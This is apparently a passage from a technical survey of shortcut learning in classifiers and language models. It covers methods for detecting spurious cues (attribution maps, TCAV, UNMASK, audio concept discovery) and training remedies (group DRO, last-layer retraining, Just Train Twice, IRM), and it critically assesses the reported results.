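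| Type of map | Bone age, defective model | Bone age, clean model | Dog breeds, defective model | Dog breeds, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could wrongly conclude that the model was using it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the ideal more closely for the clean model than for the defective one. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

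Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an engineer who has only images without the cue. They compared the defective model's maps of such images with the clean model's, and concluded that the maps would not alert her to a hospital tag. The figures are less clear-cut. For bone age, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper's rule of thumb classes as weak, so the two models' maps did look different. Still, she would have no clean model for comparison, and she could not infer from a difference between maps that a tag had caused it.

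These results are compatible with the discovery of the watermark. PASCAL VOC contained many horse pictures with the watermark, and SpRAy covered all of them, so nobody had to choose the right picture to inspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses its own measure to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues.

### Concepts inside the network

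A heatmap shows where a cue is but not what it is. Concept-based methods look for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to something a person can name. In the method known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a tester collects images with the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images without it. She records the activations that both sets produce in one layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector *v*, which points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of a class to the concept is

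*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where *a* is the layer's activations for an image and *h* computes the class score from them. If *S* is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "tag" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. All the images used to find *v* should come from one class, because otherwise the vector may mix the tag with the features of the class that usually has it.

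Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with the planted cues and with six clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, for which a radiologist had annotated images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between defective and clean models, so a tester who had not thought of hospital tags would have had no warning.

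In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some groups saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training examples that most influenced the prediction, while control groups saw only predictions. The researchers told half the groups about possible spurious cues. The control groups gave the defective classifier a median rating of 4. All the groups that saw explanations but were not told about the cues gave it a 3, and only the group that saw TCAV scores and was told about them gave it a 2.

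The explanations may have made people somewhat more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training examples also gave the clean classifier a 3. People could give a low rating without having identified the cue.

Some methods find concepts without being given a list of them. ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) cuts images into segments and clusters the segments. Adebayo and colleagues expect it to find a tag but not a blur, because a blur isn't contained in a segment the way a tag is.

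Sparse autoencoders work on activations instead of image segments. Researchers train a second network to rebuild the activations of one layer from a large set of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input:

loss = ‖*a* − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction in the layer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A person or a language model then names each feature from the inputs that activate it most, whereas TCAV starts with a named concept. Naming the features afterwards can expose a cue that nobody thought of, but somebody has to recognise it among thousands of features, and the cue may not correspond to any single feature.

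### What do the errors have in common?

A shortcut causes errors wherever it contradicts the label, so those errors should resemble one another. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would misclassify only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and someone who looked at these errors together would almost certainly notice the backgrounds.

Finding a shortcut by grouping errors is harder in real networks. A network that fits every Waterbirds training image has no training errors to group, so the errors have to come from an earlier stage of training or from held-out data. Just Train Twice uses a first model's errors as a stand-in for the minority groups, without identifying the cue. DOMINO, a method for images, groups systematic errors using a model that represents images and text in the same space, so it can describe each group in words. Another method clusters the network's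 internal representations, but it only numbers the groups and doesn't describe them.

These methods need data that contain exceptions to the shortcut. The training set of stars and moons has none, so a network that classifies by position makes no errors on similar pictures. A group of errors may also have other causes, such as wrong labels, blurred photographs or rare species. SpurLens, a tool for multimodal models, compares accuracy on images with and without a proposed cue, but the two sets may also differ in other ways.

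### UNMASK: proposing cues as short programs

*UNMASK* (August 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers and tests the method on BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI. In the discovery step, the language model GPT-4o received 5,000 examples, balanced across the three labels, in small batches without their labels. It proposed surface patterns that should not matter to the task and wrote each one as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".

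This produced 625 candidates. A second language model checked whether each program matched its description, and further steps removed duplicates, leaving 172. The pipeline then ran every program on the examples and tested whether its cue appeared with a label more often than chance would explain, correcting for the large number of tests. A cue had to pass on one part of the data and on a second, held-out part. The developers kept the ten cues with the highest combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

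"Precision" here is P(label | cue), the share of examples with the cue that have the associated label. It is not the share of discoveries that are real shortcuts, which *UNMASK* does not measure directly. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the label with and without the cue.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Precision | Change in probability of label after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
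|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 0.39 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 0.60 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 0.53 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 0.72 | −6.8 | BERT only |
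| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 0.83 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last two columns come from the causal verification step. First, the pipeline checks examples in which the cue is present but the associated label is wrong. If the model does not predict that label unusually often, the pipeline drops the cue. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the cue, changing as little as possible and keeping the correct label. The Python line confirms that the cue is gone, and the second language model checks whether the label is still correct. A cue passes if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by an average of more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

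Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa, and the results were the same across all three training runs of each model. A cue's precision was a poor predictor of its effect. The cue of sharing more than two words had the lowest precision of the ten, only slightly above the one-third expected by chance, but removing it had the largest effect.

*UNMASK* cites the cue in the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on the cue. This evidence is weak because the test used only 27 pairs of examples and, by the paper's own estimate, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average drop was also larger than for two of the cues that passed the test for BERT. A better example is the cue in the fourth row, whose removal had almost no effect on RoBERTa in a test with 78 pairs.

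The edits may also introduce error. A reviewer checked 100 of those that the second language model had accepted. The cue was gone in 98, and the label was still correct in 94 overall, but in only 45 of the 50 from NLI. Some of the failures came from softening a word, such as changing "never" to "rarely". A contradiction may then become neutral, and a good model *should* lower its probability for contradiction. In the worst case, if 10% of the edits changed the label and the model's probability for the original label fell from 100% to 0% on each of them, the average drop would be 10 points even if the model used no shortcut.

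The reviewer considered the five NLI failures borderline, so the real distortion is probably smaller. For three cues, the same edits changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than three points while BERT's fell by about 7 to 10, so faulty edits can hardly explain BERT's result for those three. For the six cues confirmed on both models, faulty edits could account for part of the effect.

The developers also ran the pipeline on film reviews. It found words such as "excellent" that predicted a positive label, but none of the 13 cues with enough examples to test had a significant effect on BERT. BERT may still have used these words, because the edit presumably had to leave or add other signs of approval to keep a review positive, and BERT could rely on those instead.

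On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, six of the ten selected cues mentioned religion, race or sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search looked for single words associated with a label, and its top ten results were all insults. But *UNMASK* can find only cues that a line of Python can detect, so it misses cues such as a writing style or a topic with no fixed vocabulary. It also often removes several cues in one edit, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

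### Listening for shortcuts in audio classifiers

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes built a pipeline that needs only the classifier's outputs (*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, 2026). They tested it with five pairs of sounds from AudioSet Strong, a collection of recordings with timed labels. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips where the target sound occurs with the other sound, such as applause with laughter, and another on clips where it does not. They created the correlations by choosing clips, not by mixing sounds artificially.

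The pipeline divides a recording into 100-millisecond segments and repeatedly masks some of them to see how the classifier's output changes. It uses these changes to estimate each segment's importance, then keeps roughly the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, then caption what remains. For each captioning model, a language model reads the captions of 30 clips per class and extracts five recurring concepts. A concept counts as valid if at least three captioning models produced it.

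To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, the researchers tested them on target clips with and without sound. Each score below is the average of two accuracies, one on target clips and one on all other clips.

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with the sound: score with → without | Trained without the sound: score with → without | Concept found for the accompanying sound |
|---|---|---|---|
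| Applause, laughter | 94.3% → 86.8% | 80.1% → 89.9% | "Laughter" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% → 79.7% | 82.1% → 85.6% | None |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% → 71.3% | 84.5% → 76.2% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% → 76.7% | 81.3% → 80.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% → 57.9% | 82.9% → 82.9% | "Speaking" |

Four of the five classifiers trained with an accompanying sound did significantly worse on clips without it, and Bolaños and colleagues count these as learned shortcuts. The exception was the dog classifier, for which the pipeline correctly reported no clock. Bolaños and colleagues write that the comparison isolates the effect of the accompanying sound, but the clips with and without it are different recordings. Even the bird classifier trained without wind did 8.3 points better on the clips with wind, which could explain nearly half of the 17.6-point drop for the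 one trained with wind. For the other three shortcuts, testing the classifiers trained without the accompanying sound gives no reason to think that the clips with it were easier.

The pipeline clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, as "Continuous Sound". A person who listened to the clips might work out the connection, but the clue would be easy to overlook. One captioning model identified the wind, but the others did not, so the vote discarded its answer.

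The researchers report no false alarms, but when a classifier has learned no shortcut, they count the pipeline as successful if any concept it reports matches the target, whatever else it reports. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline also reported "Crowd Noise", "Beep" and "Explosion". Crowd sounds were common in the applause clips, so the classifier may have used them. The pipeline may have introduced the beeps, since music can sound like a beep when silence cuts it off abruptly. The researchers present these concepts as a strength of the method, but they did not test whether the classifier relied on them. There was only one planted correlation that the classifier did not learn, so the false-alarm rate remains uncertain.

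### From a candidate to a confirmed shortcut

The methods differ most in where the candidate cue comes from, which also determines what they are likely to miss.

| Method | Needs | Likely to miss | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps with SpRAy | Access to the network; inputs containing the cue | Cues without a clear location, such as blur | Remove the highlighted region, or paste it into other images |
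| TCAV | Access to the network; examples of a named concept | Concepts nobody names | Add the concept to inputs that lack it |
| Sparse features | Access to the network; many activations; someone to name the features | Cues spread over many features | Switch the feature off inside the network |
| Grouping errors | Labelled data with exceptions to the shortcut | Shortcuts that always work on the available data | Edit the shared cue in the errors |
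| *UNMASK* | Labelled text; predicted probabilities; two language models | Cues that a line of code can't detect | Rewrite the text without the cue (built in) |
| Audio pipeline | Classifier outputs; several captioning models | Sounds the captioning models can't describe | Mute the sound, or add it to other clips |

The most convincing interventions work in both directions. Removing the watermark, for example, weakened the answer "horse", and adding it produced that answer. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can easily test this by pasting the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and counting how many answers change, without an explanation method or access to the network's internals. TCAV is more useful for cues that are hard to edit, such as a patient's age or posture.

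An intervention can establish that a model relies on a cue, but not that the cue is spurious. In the CivilComments experiment, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points, more than removing any of the references to identity did. Those words are not necessarily a spurious cue, because insults are part of what makes many comments toxic. Adebayo and colleagues leave it to people who know the subject to judge whether a cue is spurious, even one as obvious as a hospital tag.

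## Can training be changed so that a model does not rely on the shortcut?

A shortcut such as a hospital tag or an image background gives the right answer on most training examples, so every remedy needs information that the labels don't contain. Some methods need a record of the spurious feature for each training example, while others need only a small balanced dataset or a guess about which examples the shortcut gets wrong.

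### A group label for every example

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires the most. Sagawa and colleagues tested it in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, using groups defined by the bird and the background. Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the weight. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ)

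where θ stands for the network's weights and *L*_g is the average loss on group *g*. The developer needs the group labels during training, but the network doesn't receive them as input.

Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give every group a weight *q*_g and alternate between two updates. In simplified form:

1. Multiply each *q*_g by e^(η*L*_g), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
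2. Take a gradient step on the network's weights to reduce the sum of *q*_g × *L*_g.

Suppose a network relies on the background. Its loss is 0.1 on each of the two groups where the background matches the bird and 2 on each of the two where it doesn't. If all four groups start with a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.5, the weights become 0.14 for each matching group and 0.36 for each mismatched one. After another update with the same losses, they are 0.07 and 0.43. The mismatched groups make up 5% of the images but have 87% of the weight.

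A simpler option is to sample every group equally often. With settings chosen in the same way, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling makes the rarest MultiNLI group about 23 times as frequent, which apparently gave that group too much weight relative to the others. Group DRO reduces a group's relative weight once its loss is lower than that of the other groups.

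If the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex case with two examples where the best compromise has a loss of at most 0.6 on either example, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

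### Group DRO needs regularisation

A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation to keep networks from memorising the exceptions. They either increased the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1 or stopped training early. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds.

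| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

In the last row, the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the ERM result there depends on group labels. The 88.0% for rebalancing, which had an average accuracy of 95.1%, also depends on them.

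Regularisation alone made ERM much worse, because when a network cannot fit everything, minimising the average loss lowers accuracy on the rare groups. Group DRO instead loses some accuracy on the common ones. Under standard settings, group DRO was already 17 points better than ERM in the worst group on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Their description does fit MultiNLI and also CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the network had to classify by hair colour.

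Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To compensate, the researchers added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 2, the value that did best on validation data, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training then continues to reduce the smaller group's loss until it is well below the larger group's. With the strong weight penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

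### A small balanced set

A network that has learned to recognise birds but gives the background too much weight may not need to be fully retrained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The developer trains a network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this retraining as a logistic regression on the features that the network computes for each image.

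Retraining the last layer is fast, and only the balanced set needs group labels. Delzer and Bender report that in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to get results similar to group DRO's.

Retraining only a linear layer can succeed only if the frozen layers already compute features that indicate the bird, as Tsoy and Konstantinov's results with hybrid networks also suggested. The frozen layers still represent the background too, so retraining changes how the network uses the shortcut feature without removing it.

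The balanced set should consist of images the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused 32 training images, eight from each group. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error signal to change the last layer. Retraining worked better on microscope images of ovarian follicles, where there were 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

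They also suggest that information about simple features, such as the brightness of a square, may be easier to separate in earlier layers. Alternatively, the networks may never have learned the core feature properly, because in most cases the researchers trained them from scratch on 800 images. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that deep feature reweighting assumes, without theoretical justification, that the network learns both features. In their XOR model, the assumption fails when exceptions are vanishingly rare.

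### A known cue

Sometimes a developer knows the cue and can train a model that uses nothing else, such as an NLI classifier that receives only the hypothesis. In a product of experts, this biased model helps with the answers during training, so the main model has less reason to learn the cue. The two models' probabilities for each label are multiplied together and rescaled:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*_main(*y*) × *p*_biased(*y*)

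Training adjusts the main model to reduce the loss of the combined prediction. Afterwards, the developer discards the biased model and uses the main model alone.

The earlier logistic regression example, with its 95% reliable spurious feature, shows why this can work. Suppose the biased model gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that the spurious feature indicates. Before the main model has learned anything, the error signal is 0.05 on ordinary examples and 0.95 on exceptions. The average push on the main model's spurious weight is therefore

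0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

compared with 0.45 in ordinary training. The core weight still receives a push of 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0095. This is about a fifth of its original push, but it no longer has a stronger competitor.

The main model can also overcorrect. As it learns the core feature in this example, its weight on the spurious feature becomes negative, so on its own it treats the cue as evidence against the usual label. That may be one reason the method can reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested a product of experts with BERT on NLI, checking claims against evidence, and recognising duplicate questions. Compared with ERM, it raised average o.o.d. accuracy from 50.7% to 61.0% but lowered average i.d. accuracy from 87.8% to 86.5%.

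### No group labels during training

*Just Train Twice* proposes a way to find the exceptions without knowing the cue:

1. Train a preliminary model with ERM, using regularisation so that it does not fit everything, and record which training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train the final model with extra weight on those examples.

If a model misclassified exactly the 240 Waterbirds images whose background contradicts the label, giving each a weight of 19 would make them count about as much as the other 4,555 together.

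The method relies on the network learning the shortcut first. The logistic regression example fits this assumption, because the model misclassified only the exceptions early in training. A developer who waited until it classified everything correctly would have found no errors to upweight. Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption is also reasonable for Waterbirds, where their early-stopped ERM network correctly classified only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group.

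The developer still has to decide when to stop training the preliminary model and how much extra weight to use. *Just Train Twice* allows for group labels on a much smaller validation set to guide these choices, so the method greatly reduces the need for labels but may not eliminate it. Balancing the classes may be a simpler way to get some of the benefit. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes that this can also improve group robustness, even without considering groups. In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds, which can bias an ordinary network toward predicting "landbird" when an image is ambiguous.

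Korakakis and colleagues' own method, InterpoLated Learning, also starts with the errors of a weaker model but uses them differently. It calls the examples that a small language model gets wrong "minority" examples and the rest "majority" examples. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example, the method mixes in the internal representation of a randomly chosen minority example with the same label:

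*z* = (1 − λ) × *z*_majority + λ × *z*_minority

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. In a dataset where entailed hypotheses usually share many words with the premise, the model would receive a blend of such a pair and an entailed pair with little overlap. The label remains correct for both, but high overlap becomes a less reliable sign of it.

In the same tests on three text tasks, InterpoLated Learning averaged 67.1% on o.o.d. data, compared with 63.2% for group DRO, 62.8% for last-layer retraining and 62.2% for Just Train Twice. Its i.d. accuracy was 87.4%, only slightly below ERM's. It also improved larger models, including T5 with 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. The method's developers ran these comparisons, so independent tests would be useful. Even the best method was about 20 points less accurate on o.o.d. data than on i.d. data.

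### Keeping only the hard examples

Developers sometimes discard training data to save computation, often keeping the examples that are hardest for a model. Exceptions to a shortcut tend to be hard, so keeping them might also make models more robust. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this by training models on these subsets, called coresets. One of their measures of difficulty was EL2N, the distance between a preliminary model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data.

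| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| As balanced across groups as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% | 57.6% |
| Hardest by EL2N | 74.6% | 38.3% | 46.0% |
| Easiest by EL2N | 30.2% | 79.0% | 46.0% |

On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 40% of images improved worst-group accuracy by 25 points, about two-thirds of the improvement from balancing, without any background labels. Most of the correlation between bird and background remained. A subset of this size cannot be perfectly balanced, because it has 1,918 images and only 240 images in the full training set show a bird on a mismatched background. Those images could make up at most 12.5% of the subset.

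Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend prioritising difficult examples when nobody has labelled the spurious feature, provided the subset is large enough. But on CelebA, keeping the easiest examples did about 41 points better than keeping the hardest, which is a strong reason not to rely on this approach.

When the researchers kept less than about 10% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was low even with the hardest examples, where the correlation between bird and background was weakest. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of group balance, they compared subsets with the same number of images from each group. Choosing the hardest images within each group made models about as robust as choosing at random, or less so. Hard examples include mislabelled and very unusual images, which also matters for methods like Just Train Twice that give extra weight to examples the model gets wrong.

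### Several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires the developer to divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals, but not to name the spurious feature. It looks for features Φ for which the same classifier *w* is optimal in every environment:

min over Φ and *w* of Σ *R*_e(*w*, Φ), such that *w* minimises *R*_e(*w*, Φ) for every environment *e*

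where *R*_e is the average loss in environment *e*. In Colored MNIST, the digit indicates the label 75% of the time. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses colour should be more confident in the second environment, with log odds of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 instead of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The best log odds for the digit are log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. The digit therefore meets the condition and colour does not, although colour is the better predictor on the training data.

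The condition is difficult to enforce in a neural network. A common approximation, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output by a factor of 1 and adds a penalty if changing that factor would reduce the loss in any environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that this approximation can miss the invariant feature even on very simple problems close to those that motivated IRM. The resulting model can do worse in new environments than one trained with ERM. Even when IRM finds the right invariance, it may choose a suboptimal predictor because the loss can differ between environments.

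Kamath and colleagues also found IRM extremely fragile to sampling. One possible reason is that even the core feature may not meet IRM's condition exactly in a finite sample. In Colored MNIST, for example, the digit might match the label 74% of the time in one environment and 76% in the other, so the best log odds would be 1.05 and 1.15.

The invariant risk minimization (IRM) condition also does not exclude a spurious feature that is equally reliable in all the training environments. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, IRM would not rule it out, even if the correlation disappeared at the next hospital.

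### Why some extra information is unavoidable

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot discover the environments for itself without further assumptions or additional information. Two imaginary worlds illustrate the problem. Each has two equally common environments, and in each environment the digit and the colour match the label independently of each other.

| | Digit matches label | Colour matches label | Core feature |
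|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other | Digit |
| World B | 70% in one, 80% in the other | 85% in both environments | Colour |

Once the environments are pooled, the data from the two worlds have exactly the same distribution. In both, the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time, and each combination of digit, colour and label has the same frequency in one world as in the other. An algorithm that receives only pooled data cannot distinguish the worlds, however much data it receives. If it learns to use the digit in world A, it will also do so in world B, where the digit is spurious.

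Just Train Twice gets around this by assuming that whatever the network learns first is the shortcut. The assumption suits Waterbirds, but it would be wrong for a classifier that sorts fruit by ripeness, where colour is easy to learn and also relevant. Lin and colleagues instead use auxiliary information about each example to work out the environments while training the model.

### How do the methods compare when data are scarce?

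Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the datasets, settings and competing methods used to test it. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender instead applied five methods to the same ResNet-18 networks, using nine versions of five image datasets. Each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images, except in the follicle images.

Three methods based on explanations were tested alongside group DRO and last-layer retraining. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both start with a concept activation vector for the spurious feature, as TCAV does. P-ClArC replaces each image's activation along that direction with a constant, while RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a generative model to edit each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher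 then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label.

The first two columns below are averages over the nine versions, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results with correct group labels. "Average" gives each group equal weight. The last column is for one version of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose colouring differs between hospitals.

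| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group, Camelyon17 (asymmetric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% | 42.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 75.6% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 65.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 54.9% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 36.2% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better and that CFKD, which Bender helped develop, was the most consistent. But they tested the older methods under less than ideal conditions. They gave last-layer retraining no new images, and they started group DRO from networks that had already mostly fitted the training data, which is when Sagawa and colleagues found it helps least. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, supplied a great deal of information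 about the intended rule.

Settings for the methods that used group labels were hard to choose because there were so few validation images from the rare groups. In the versions with two rare groups, those groups had only four validation images between them. A network that guessed on these images would get all four right one time in sixteen, so a search over 100 such networks would find about six with a perfect score. For one version of the CelebA hair-colour task, P-ClArC did best on validation data when applied after the first layer, but best on test data when applied after the sixth. Researchers can detect this kind of mistake because they have a large test set with enough examples from the rare groups, which a developer with 1,000 images usually lacks.

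## Do large language models and multimodal models still take shortcuts?

Models released in 2026 still take shortcuts, although word overlap already misled GPT-4 much less than it had misled BERT. The biggest change is that it is now harder to know which cues a model could have learned. A developer who fine-tunes BERT on MultiNLI can count how often negation appears with the contradiction label. A large language model learns from an enormous and often undisclosed collection of text, and the user then describes a task in a prompt, so there may be no labelled training set to search for cues. Nobody outside the company can be certain which test data are out-of-distribution.

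### Shortcuts from the examples in a prompt

With in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains four labeled film reviews, and both positive ones happen to end with a plus sign. If the model then labels a scathing review "positive" because it ends with a plus sign, it has picked up a shortcut from the prompt.

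*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) put triggers of this kind into prompts and reported that models tend to use them even without parameter updates. Gradient starvation on the examples can't explain this, since no gradient descent takes place. Presumably the models learned during pretraining to continue any regularity in a text, and a plus sign can predict the label as regularly as sentiment does. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) review the growing number of studies in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*.

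This kind of shortcut is easier to prevent than most because a developer can read all four examples and delete the plus signs, which isn't feasible with a dataset as large as MultiNLI. But examples can also bias a model's answers when they contain no obvious trigger.

### Misleading cues in a standard task

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on NLI. They point out that earlier work on prompts had covered only GPT-2 and OPT, with triggers as simple as letters or signs. Their own test, Shortcut Suite, starts with 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI examples and adds six sets with misleading cues. Three sets come from HANS, whose sentences tempt a model to infer entailment from shared words. For the other three, the researchers altered the ordinary examples:

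- *Negation:* they added a true but irrelevant statement to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
- *Position:* they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at different places.
- *Style:* they used another model to rewrite the premise in the English of the Bible.

They gave the models either no solved examples or three random ones from MultiNLI, and asked for the answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). The HANS columns below show accuracy on non-entailed sentences, where relying on overlap gives the wrong answer.

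| Model and prompt | Ordinary MultiNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent | Negation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 83.9% | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples, reasoning | 81.3% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| LLaMA2 7B, three examples | 40.2% | 75.3% | 59.5% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
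| LLaMA2 70B, no examples | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA2 70B, three examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA2 70B, no examples, reasoning | 60.3% | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% | 56.6% |

BERT was about as accurate as GPT-4 on MultiNLI but scored no more than 16% on any of the three HANS columns. GPT-4 therefore appears to have relied far less on overlap, although its HANS scores may be inflated because the dataset had been public for years and GPT-4 may have seen it during training.

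Three examples made LLaMA2 70B answer "entailment" on nearly every HANS sentence. GPT-3.5-Turbo shifted the same way. On the constituent sentences, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 96.7% where entailment was correct and fell from 40.2% to 9.3% where it was not. Three examples are too few to establish a link between word overlap and entailment, so they may have strengthened a tendency the models already had.

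Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. The LLaMA2 results with three examples fit this conclusion, since accuracy on all three HANS columns fell as model size increased from 7B to 13B to 70B. Without examples, the 70B model did better than the 7B model on all three. GPT-4 did best overall. The conclusion therefore seems to hold for one family of models under one kind of prompt.

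The negation results are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 lost 31.3 points when the researchers added an irrelevant negation, but it lost 18.2 points on the position set, where the added phrases contain no negation, so strange text evidently causes errors by itself. A model might also answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention that green is not red. That would be a misunderstanding of the task, not a negation shortcut.

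All eight models date from 2023, so their scores are not a reliable guide to current models. The arithmetic tests allow a better comparison over time because later researchers repeated them.

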